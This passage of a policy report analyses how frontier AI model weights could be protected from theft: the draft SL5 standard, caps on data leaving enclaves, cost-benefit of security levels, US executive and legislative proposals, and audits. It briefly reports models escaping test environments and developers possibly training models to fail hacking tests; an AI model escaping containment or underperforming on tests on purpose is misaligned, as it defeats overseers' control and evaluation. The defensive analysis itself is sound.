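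Congress asked for a progress update within 180 days of enactment, or by about 16 June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework. The update goes to the congressional defence committees, and the section does not require anyone to publish it.

### What SL5 would involve

The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most detailed public description of the top security level. Version 0.1 is deliberately incomplete, covering the requirements that take years to prepare for, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaving most ordinary controls to existing government standards.

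The developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, but they can try untested code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with no direct access to the weights.

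Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The developer sets the limit based on the model's size, low enough that stealing the weights over the network would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. At about half a megabit per second, copying out the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take a year. The same limit lets the enclave send about 16,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token, which is enough for about 320 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second. A developer running thousands of these agents would hit the limit.

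Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways around this, such as keeping a model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only its answers. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, the same connection would serve about 3,200 agents. But a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, at some loss of quality, could get them out in three months. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing.

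Staff fall into five tiers by level of access, and each higher tier faces stricter checks and monitoring. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Electronic equipment gives off signals that a skilled attacker can read from a distance, so the rooms block radio signals and have no windows unless safety codes require them, and the machines that process the weights stand in shielded racks.

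RAND's earlier description exempted models in production use from complete isolation, but the new draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the network. A developer could hardly sell access to a model whose only copies are on that network. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to become increasingly valuable for the research they do inside the company. That may turn out to be true, but until it does, an SL5 designation under this draft would in practice also prevent the public from using the model. An authority that wants to keep protection and release separate would need to add rules for a copy that serves customers.

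The standard applies to "covered models", which each organisation designates by setting its own capability thresholds. A developer could therefore follow the standard faithfully and decide that none of its models is covered.

### Whether code and methods need the same level

A thief who can't get the weights may try to steal the code and techniques that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate set of five levels for protecting such techniques, matched to the same five classes of attacker, and identify 44 ways of stealing them. The experts they consulted rated human methods, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Staff also give techniques away by accident, at conferences or over dinner, and a limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent that.

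Protecting techniques at the top two security levels would restrict people more than machines. A developer would have to divide its researchers into groups that know only part of the work, limit their travel and communication, and vet them to government standards, perhaps with government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for techniques than for weights. They think a recognisably normal company could still reach the third level.

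Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a company that wants to protect its techniques also has to secure the weights to a suitable level. It can reasonably guard the weights more strictly than the techniques.

Whether a model's training techniques need as much protection as its weights depends on who might steal them. A terrorist group could use stolen weights as a working model, but it couldn't use stolen techniques without a great many chips and people to run them. A state with its own large data centres could use either, and might prefer the techniques because they would improve every model it trained afterwards. So if the authority designates a model because of what small groups could do with it, strict protection for the weights and ordinary good practice for the techniques makes sense. If the worry is a rival state catching up in AI research, protecting the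 techniques only with ordinary good practice would undo much of the benefit of securing the weights.

Section 1513 includes methods in the system that contractors must protect, and the draft SL5 standard's critical assets include research that would let others build comparable models. Neither requires the same measures for methods as for weights, and an authority shouldn't either. It should protect only the few most important techniques at the higher level and accept that the rest will leak within a year or two.

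### When a higher level pays for itself

An authority can check its choice by comparing the cost of a higher level with the losses it should prevent. All the figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose that moving a developer from SL3 to SL4 costs $600 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 percent to 5 percent. The higher level pays for itself if:

harm from a theft > yearly cost ÷ reduction in the yearly chance of theft

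SL4 is worth its cost if a theft would do more than $4 billion in harm ($600 million ÷ 0.15). The harm should include only what the thief could not have done with a downloadable model.

The result depends heavily on two probabilities that nobody knows.

| Yearly chance of theft at the lower level | At the higher level | Harm at which $600 million a year breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | $1.7 billion |
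| 20% | 5% | $4 billion |
| 20% | 10% | $6 billion |
| 20% | 15% | $12 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $12 billion |
| 2% | 0.5% | $40 billion |

The risk falls by three-quarters in both the second and last rows, but the break-even harm differs by a factor of ten. A claim that a measure "reduces the risk of theft by 75 percent" is therefore no use without an estimate of how likely theft was to begin with.

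RAND's experts disagreed so much about the upper levels that their views could justify almost any row of the table. If the optimists are right about SL3, going above it barely reduces the risk and isn't worth paying for. If the pessimists are right about SL5, even that level barely reduces the risk from the most capable states and isn't worth paying for as a defence against them. Spending heavily on the top levels makes sense only if the truth lies somewhere in between. That is plausible, since real operations fail for many reasons, but it is a judgement and the authority should record it as one.

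The authority should also compare each level with the one just below it, because comparing only the lowest and highest can lead it to choose the wrong level. Suppose moving from SL4 to SL5 costs another $3 billion a year and cuts the chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent. That step breaks even if a theft would do $75 billion of harm. If a theft would do only $20 billion of harm, staying at SL3 has an expected cost of $4 billion a year. SL5 has a slightly lower total of $3.8 billion, made up of $3.6 billion for security and $0.2 billion in expected losses. But SL4 totals only $1.6 billion, with $0.6 billion for security and $1 billion in expected losses.

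A developer that counted only its own losses would get a different answer. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, cutting the annual chance of theft by 15 percentage points is worth $150 million a year to the company and $1.5 billion a year to everyone together. The company would turn down a $600 million upgrade that is clearly worth having overall. Nevo expects companies to choose too little security partly for this reason, which is a good argument for letting someone else set the level.

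### Whether SL5 is out of reach

The simplest objection to designating anything at SL5 is that nobody can provide it. RAND thought so in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues describe what is still missing. The AI chips on sale lack some of the protections they want, and manufacturers need years to design new chips. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to find training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned, and it is uncertain whether anyone will.

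Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. In May it wrote in its roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, including work on what would have to change for it to operate without outside connections. It planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. By the end of November, Mathur reports, it had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Its doubts in May therefore look somewhat too pessimistic. But Anthropic also said that it had not focused on physical security to match, and a prototype without guards, shielding and vetted staff falls far short of SL5.

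The missing pieces matter more for some threats than for others. Screening for poisoned data mainly protects against sabotage. The cap on outgoing data works against theft over the network even if nobody solves the screening problem, and developers could install it much sooner than they could get new chips. An authority worried about theft could require the enclaves, the data limits and the two-person rules first. These measures would not amount to SL5, because someone could still carry a drive out of the building, but they would make theft by a state considerably harder.

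The authority still has to decide what to do with a model that needs SL5 before SL5 exists. It could forbid the training run, which is the safest course but would be extremely controversial. It could quietly designate the model at SL4, but then its records would wrongly show that the model was adequately protected. The more honest course is to record that the model needs SL5, require the best protection the developer can build now, and limit the number of copies and the number of people who work with them. Ministers would then know that the model was exposed and could decide whether to accept the risk.

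### Whether strict security slows research

The second common objection has more evidence. Researchers used to trying an idea in minutes would have to wait for new code to be tested and signed before it could access the weights. Training across several sites might become impossible, because anything above the data limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main open questions. Anthropic built its prototypes largely to measure lost productivity, but its October update gives no figure.

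A recent delay gives a rough idea of how much time security work can take. According to Mathur, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to raise its safety and security standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Only part of the delay is for protection against theft, because some of it is for making the model's behaviour safer.

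A six-week delay is large in a race between companies that are a few months apart. It would use up a smaller share of the lead over Chinese developers, about 12 to 23 percent, given Mathur's general estimate of six to 12 months. A theft could erase nearly all of that lead at once. Suppose the lead is nine months and better security cuts the yearly chance of losing it by 15 percentage points, as in the earlier example. Security would then save an average of 1.35 months of lead a year, or just under six weeks. With those invented odds, a six-week delay each year would roughly cancel out the lead saved, before counting any harm from misuse. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of security, because a thief with the weights would still lack the people and methods to build the next model.

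An authority that counted only the cost of buildings and guards would set the security level too high, because security also slows research. Building secure facilities delays a developer once, but slower daily work continues for as long as the rules apply. A developer permanently slowed by 10 percent loses about five weeks of work every year. If its research is worth $10 billion a year, that slowdown adds $1 billion to the yearly cost of the higher security level and raises the break-even harm from $4 billion to about $10.7 billion.

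How much the security rules slow a company's research depends on how many people they affect. The draft SL5 standard applies its strictest rules only inside the enclaves, and it suggests that the most capable models could plan experiments there while weaker models outside carry them out. If only a tenth of a company's researchers need direct access to the weights and the rules halve their speed, the company loses about 5 percent of its research output, provided the other researchers don't have to wait for them. It would lose 50 percent if the same rules covered everyone. Most developers have never had to work out which researchers need direct access, and doing so before any designation would take little effort.

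## Who decides, and how much of the test is public

Two careful officials could read the same test results and choose different security levels, because each has to guess who would attack and how much harm a theft would do. Ideally, whoever decides understands the models, knows what foreign intelligence services can do, has no stake in the outcome, and has to justify the decision to someone else. No existing institution does well on all four criteria.

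| Possible decider | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Best on its own model | Knows its own methods, but little about foreign spies | Poor, because it pays for the security | To its owners, and to the public only where a law requires it |
| An intelligence agency | Strong on hacking and espionage, weaker on biology | Best | Free of the developers, but has its own uses for the models | Mostly behind closed doors |
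| A civilian standards body | Strong on measurement | Some, through cleared staff | Fairly good, though it works closely with industry | Publishes its work, but usually cannot enforce it |
| A regulator under statute | Would have to hire it | Whatever the law grants | Good if developers do not control its funding or staff | To courts and the legislature |
| An international body | Would borrow it from members | Worst | Free of the companies, but not of member states | To governments, loosely |

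### What each could contribute

The developer has the model and the first test results, so it can act fastest, as OpenAI did with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment. But OpenAI alone had written the threshold and decided what should happen if a model crossed it.

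A company that writes its own standard can also rewrite it. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude more insiders, shortly before it had to meet that standard. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* presumes that Anthropic could not have met the old version. That motive is a guess, but the timing is reason enough not to let companies change a standard just before they have to meet it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked US Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards instead. They argued that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies keep their own commitments.

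The NSA probably knows better than any developer what an OC4 or OC5 attacker would try, because it breaks into foreign networks itself. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 plan from the think tank IAPS, would have the agency extend its existing industry partnerships to the developers and data centres that hold frontier weights, and offer them help with detecting threats. This would use the NSA's knowledge without making it the judge. As a judge it would have a conflict of interest, because it could use the best hacking models itself and might care more about getting early access to a model than about the slow work of securing the developer's copies.

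Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed that NIST, the civilian US standards institute, write risk-based standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the choice of NIST because it usually issues voluntary guidance, which it develops with companies and revises often. This approach works well for security techniques, which change quickly, but less well for designating which training runs and weights need protection, because a developer that finds SL4 too expensive can ignore voluntary guidance.

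A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would assign testing to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and already employ scientists with security clearances. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, sometimes with classified tests. It could also demand the weights, which would create another copy to guard. The department could propose a different definition of covered models, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it, which is a slow way to adjust a threshold when training methods may improve threefold in a year.

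An international body would have the hardest time keeping secrets. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that Britain's Turing Institute has called for international testing and verification regimes. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that the United Nations wants a common framework for managing AI risks. But the body's members would include the states whose spies SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, and each inspector with access to weights would be one more person who could copy them. The body could still agree on what each level means, so that a model guarded at SL4 in one country is not held at SL2 in another country's data centre.

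It is probably best to divide the work. The NSA would advise on attackers and run the secret hacking tests, and a civilian body would write the thresholds. A regulator with powers from Congress would sign each designation and defend it in court. This takes longer than leaving the work to one office, but it gives someone outside the NSA a chance to catch its mistakes.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

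President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

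The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than the 30 days.

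The order adds that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The label "covered frontier model" does not require developers to protect their weights. Its only security conditions concern the government's access to the model, which must come with safeguards against leaks and disloyal insiders. A developer that knows its model is covered could leave the weights on a badly secured server and still comply with the order.

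Tying the label to a security level would be easy to draft, and the order already lets a developer ask about a model before finishing it, when protection is most useful. But a president cannot require developers to meet that level alone, because an executive order can impose new requirements only by using powers that Congress has already granted (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The government could put the requirement in its contracts, or Congress could pass a law.

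The label is also too narrow for a general system of protection, because a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would never qualify for it.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI chose to reveal that it had submitted Astra. The framework remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. The framework evidently has not stopped all such sharing, because Britain's AISI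 published tests of two OpenAI models in December.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites reports that the framework applies to closed models with leading hacking abilities but not to open models. According to Semafor, people familiar with the matter told Politico that it covers only US developers' top products. According to a Politico report relayed by Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commented on a draft, asking to keep running A/B tests (comparisons between versions of a model) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

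Leaving out open models makes sense only after they have been published. If the reports are accurate, the framework would not cover a very capable model whose developer plans to publish it in three months, even though the developer might decide against publishing it after seeing the test results.

Participation is voluntary, but Campus Technology notes that the government can pressure developers through purchasing, research funding and export controls. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through two weeks of restricted release while the government was still writing the framework, and that about 100 organisations have received early access to models under unpublished criteria.

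### Nineteen days without Anthropic's models

The government went much further with Anthropic. According to De Mooy, an export-control order shut down the company's frontier models for 19 days between the signing of the executive order in June and early August. Customers such as banks, universities and health systems learned without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they relied on. The government had published no criteria for the decision and no procedure for Anthropic to get its models back.

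Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, a purpose close to preventing theft. But shutting down a service does little to stop thieves, because the weights stay on the same servers with the same protection. An order to move the weights to better-protected machines would have done more to prevent theft, and customers could have kept the service.

Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Quartz reports that the government responded by adding the company to a national security blacklist. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the shutdown, but without published criteria, neither side can show whether the government treated the company fairly.

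### Whether the test should be secret

The argument for secrecy is strong for hacking tests in particular. A good test contains working knowledge of how to break into well-protected systems. If the government published it, attackers could train their own models on the tasks or check which of their models was ready to use. Semafor's commentary adds that the government would want to keep what it learns private anyway, because it could be strategically valuable for offensive and defensive hacking.

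The other argument against publishing the test is that developers could game it. A company facing designation would want a low score, and if it had the tasks, it could train the model to fail them while leaving its general hacking skill intact. With ordinary benchmarks, the worry is that companies will train on the questions to get a high score. Changing the tasks often would help, but AISI needed five months to build one hard network.

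Critics mostly accept that the tasks should stay secret, but they object to keeping everything else secret. De Mooy wants the government to publish the categories of ability that trigger a designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking how it decides which models are security risks and whether independent experts take part. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models.

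The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, since "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. Even on the narrower reading, nobody outside the government checks the test.

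Such errors do happen, as with the faulty router in AISI's hardest network. Outsiders can allow for that fault because they know about it. If a classified test had the same fault, the government might designate several models because of it and never discover the error.

The Federation suggests a remedy that would not require publishing any of the test. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluations before the agencies decided. Several of these centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Department of Defense. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they depend on the department's money rather than developers'. This makes them better placed to resist a company than to contradict the NSA, which is part of the department. Their review also would not help a developer find out in advance whether the rule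 applies to it.

### A public line with secret tests behind it

US export rules for encryption offer a way to give developers that notice. An encryption key is a secret number, and the longer it is in bits, the more possible keys an attacker would have to try. For decades, De Mooy writes, the rules stated key lengths publicly while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An exporter could check its product's key length and know whether the rule applied. De Mooy proposes an equivalent for AI, with a public screening threshold based on computing power or capability, backed by secret tests.

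The comparison is imperfect. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so key length is a fairly direct measure of how hard a sound encryption system is to break by guessing, but neither training computation nor a score on a public hacking test measures danger that directly. The public line can therefore be used only to select which models must take the secret test. De Mooy also treats it as a screen rather than a definition of risk.

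Suppose developers finish 60 large models a year, and six are dangerous enough to meet the secret threshold. The authority sets a low public line that catches 95 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the harmless ones. It then runs about 17 secret tests a year instead of 60, and misses one dangerous model roughly every three years. If developers learn to keep their models just under the line and the catch rate for dangerous models falls to 70 percent, the authority misses almost two a year. It therefore also needs the power to test models below the line, and should use it on a few chosen at random as well as on those it suspects.

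A public threshold matters more for security protection than for release review. An unexpected release review delays a developer by at most a month under the 30-day limit, but after an unexpected SL4 designation, a developer may need many months to build the security measures it lacks. If the threshold is public, the developer can start building them when it plans the run.

### What an authority can publish

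The results of a secret test can usually be made public. AISI has reported how many attempts each model made on its networks, how often it succeeded, how many tokens it could use and which defences were missing, without giving readers a usable attack. A notice of designation could similarly state, for example, that a model with its safeguards off took control of networks with automated defences in 14 of 30 attempts, that the best downloadable model did so in two, and that the developer must therefore provide SL4 until a review on a given date. The tasks, the flaws the model exploited and the intelligence about likely thieves would stay secret.

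American practice seems to be moving the other way. According to De Mooy, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy wants the government to at least publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and to give prompt notice whenever it restricts a model.

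Prompt public notice is right when the government restricts a model's release, but it could be harmful when the government designates an unreleased model for protection. Foreign intelligence services would learn which company had a model worth stealing, perhaps before that company had finished securing it. The authority should tell the developer and a committee of Congress immediately, and tell the public when the developer releases the model or announces what it can do. Publishing yearly totals of designations is safer, but with only about five leading developers, even a total can reveal a good deal.

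### Four designs for a law

Several proposals would replace the voluntary framework with binding rules. They mostly concern safety and release, so they would need some adjustment before anyone could use them to decide who protects which weights.

| Design | Developers covered | Who sets the standard and who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Models over 10^25 FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Developers test, and at least one independent evaluator reviews the findings | The government, if deployment poses catastrophic risk |
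| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency duties, independent audits and security testing | In its sponsors' later bill, the commerce secretary |
| ARI's blueprint (August 2026) | At least 10^26 FLOP, from companies that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | The government sets minimum standards and examines developers | Named senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
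| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) | Companies developing "the most advanced" models | Several agencies set hazard levels, and federal examiners check | No power to stop a model, but penalties for hiding serious risks in defence AI |

Anthropic's proposal is the most explicit about theft. Quartz reports that it would require developers to maintain a robust security programme for model weights and training infrastructure, with fines that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. But someone would still have to decide whether "robust" means SL3 or SL5 for a given developer.

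A bill with similar ideas appeared in October, and an Anthropic spokesperson linked it to the company's framework, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr News, relaying Reuters. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge. Such a high threshold is defensible for shutting down a product that millions of people use, but it would be useless for requiring better security, because a theft rarely looks imminent beforehand.

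Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June and introduced another bill, the Frontier Act, in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The under secretary would be a natural choice to handle designation, since the post would carry legal powers and deal only with AI security.

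ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* gives the government more of the judgement. Each developer would write its own safety framework, with thresholds based on test results, and the regulator would decide whether the framework met a federal minimum. The minimum could rise from one cycle to the next, but the public's margin of safety could never fall. The blueprint also covers models that a company uses only internally, which often have the most valuable weights. But its five areas of risk don't include theft of weights, so Congress would have to add it. The rule against reducing the margin of safety would also need careful wording, because a closed model needs less protection once an equally capable open one exists.

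*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* comes closest to designation as described here. The paper, published in November 2026, names no author or organisation, so readers cannot tell whose interests it might serve. It proposes official hazard levels for AI, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would check that a model's safeguards match its hazard level and protect it from theft.

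Linking a published hazard level to a required set of safeguards is a very good idea, because developers would know what each level would cost them before they started training. But the task is harder than the comparison with nuclear material suggests. An inspector can weigh plutonium, while a model's measured ability depends on how hard the testers try. Six months might be enough to set the first levels for hacking, where good tests exist. It is too short for loss of control, which has no accepted measurement, as Khan (2026) points out when reviewing OpenAI's rival blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The paper that proposes this link also has half a dozen agencies work together without naming one to decide when they disagree.

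Congress had passed none of these proposals by late November, when Tam, in *United States*, described the federal approach as largely voluntary. Trump has said existing powers are sufficient, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they may be as many as 40 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a requirement to stop the theft of weights is one of the few measures popular enough in both parties to pass anyway. Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), published on 4 December, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.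 Testing before any use suits protection better than testing before release because it happens while the weights are still inside the company.

### Deadlines and appeals

A developer that disagrees with its label has little recourse under Executive Order 14409, which creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. De Mooy wants the government to give developers a written explanation, with only narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to a different authority. The emergency orders ARI proposes would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Senators negotiating a bill in September discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

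Many of these plans would let the developer proceed if officials are slow. De Mooy would let a model go ahead when the review period ends. Khan writes that under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a House bill of 10 November that would make NSA review mandatory. The agency would have 30 days for its review, and possibly 30 more, and the developer could deploy the model if the government did not finish in time.

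That default is reasonable for release, because otherwise an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product indefinitely. For protection from theft, the default should favour security, because nobody can recall stolen weights. During an appeal, the developer can keep working on the model, and can sell access to it if the required security level allows a copy that serves customers. At the earlier figure of $50 million for three months of protection, a 60-day appeal costs a wrongly designated developer about $33 million. The appeal body should therefore have a firm deadline, and the government could refund part of the cost to developers that win.

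Judges would also need to see the secret evidence. A court can hear it in private, and a lawyer with a security clearance can argue the developer's side without showing the client every detail. This is worse for the developer than an open hearing but much better than no hearing.

### Favouritism and small developers

A secret standard makes favouritism easy, because an official can designate one company's model and exempt a similar model from a friendlier company without having to compare the two in public. Published criteria would make the unequal treatment visible. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water utility or hospital could see whether it qualifies.

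Companies can also influence the rules that cover them. The three companies that commented jointly on the draft framework are among those it covers, and smaller developers may not have known about the draft. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own rules is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. The usual American remedy is to publish a proposed rule, take comments from everyone and give reasons for the final version. An authority could do that for the public line and the list of required protections without revealing any of its tests.

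Small developers also have less money for lawyers, cleared staff and secure buildings. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. Anthropic and ARI avoid this problem by exempting companies below a certain size. Representative Pramila Jayapal, by contrast, has proposed requiring every AI company to have a public charter. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework does not define "AI company", so it could burden many firms whose models no one would try to steal.

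Exempting companies by size is a poor way to guard against theft. Suppose a company with 80 employees spends $40 million a year on training and produces a specialised model that finds software flaws better than any model people can download. Both Anthropic's and ARI's rules would exempt the company, although its weights are as useful to a thief as those of a large company and probably easier to steal. Such cases may be rare, since ARI is right that the greatest risks currently sit with a handful of rich developers, but distillation and cheap fine-tuning will make them more common.

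It would be better to designate models by ability, regardless of the company's size, and to help small companies pay. The government could run the tests for free, since even 30 attempts on a hard network cost only a few thousand dollars, but a small company cannot afford the security itself. IAPS has proposed a small pilot project in which government and industry would run models under advanced security measures to find out what that costs. If it works, several small developers could rent space in one protected facility. A shared facility would attract more skilled thieves than any one tenant would, so it would need a higher security level than any tenant would need alone.

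## Checking that the required security is in place

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, so testing a data centre's security directly means imitating that attacker. This is feasible at the lower levels. Any decent security firm can supply the one capable person needed for SL2, and hiring the ten professionals needed for SL3 is expensive but possible. A direct test is impractical at SL5, where the auditor would need a thousand people for several years.

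Above SL3, an auditor can only inspect controls, read records and stage attacks much weaker than a state's. Somebody then has to judge from this evidence whether a state's attack would fail.

### From a level to a list of controls

The usual way to make a security level auditable is to translate it into controls, which are specific safeguards an auditor can check one at a time. NIST publishes a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues based the draft SL5 standard on this catalogue, quoting each relevant control and adding the requirements for SL5.

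One of these controls, NIST's SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires an organisation to stop data from leaving without permission and to test for exfiltration as often as it chooses. No auditor can confirm the first requirement as written, and a developer could meet the second by choosing to test every five years. ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10* shows that the testing frequency is also left blank in the strictest set of controls for cloud services that the US government buys.

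The draft SL5 standard's cap on outgoing data makes the first part checkable, but the developer chooses its size, so the authority has to supply a target. Suppose no usable copy of the earlier two-terabyte model may get out within a year, even compressed to half a terabyte. The cap then has to be about 127 kilobits per second for the whole enclave. The auditor can now go from the requirement to evidence:

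| Question | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cap low enough? | The developer's calculation | It used the full-size model, so a compressed copy gets out in three months |
| Does the cap cover every connection? | A walk along the cables with the network plan | Four connections each have the full cap, so together they allow four times the limit |
| Does the hardware enforce it? | A timed transfer of a one-gigabyte dummy file | The file arrives in less than 17 hours |
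| Can staff raise it? | An attempt from an administrator's account | The setting changes |
| Did it hold all year? | The device's own count of outgoing data | More data left than the cap allows |
| What leaves by other routes? | The register of drives, checked against the drives | A drive is missing |

A site can have every control on an auditor's list and still be easy to steal from. A cap on outbound bandwidth works when the model is much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues require other controls when it isn't. At 127 kilobits per second, for example, a thief could copy out a specialised 20-gigabyte model in about two weeks.

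A list covers only the attacks that its writers thought of. The draft SL5 list is also deliberately incomplete, so nobody could use it to certify a site at SL5 today.

The authority must also specify how thorough the audit should be. NIST's *SP 800-171Ar3*, a guide to assessing how contractors protect sensitive government information, lets the customer set an assessment's depth (how closely the auditor examines each item) and coverage (how many items the auditor examines). Checking a sample is enough to find widespread carelessness, but coverage matters a great deal against thieves, because a thief needs only one machine with a dangerous setting. If only one of 200 machines has such a setting, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and would have to check 190 for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

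### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents are the easiest evidence to get. They show that somebody has worked out the cap and decided who may enter the secure rooms, but not that anyone follows these rules. An auditor can also find bad assumptions in them, such as the calculation that ignored compression.

An inspection shows whether the controls exist on the day of the visit. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code. An auditor can repeat that test, count the guards and look for stray copies of the weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models got outside their test environments. A developer's statement that a network is isolated is therefore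 weak evidence, even if it is sincere, and the auditor has to check the isolation directly.

Test attacks persuade laymen more than any other evidence, and people often read too much into them. Still, if five testers reach the weights within a month, the site doesn't meet SL3, however good its paperwork.

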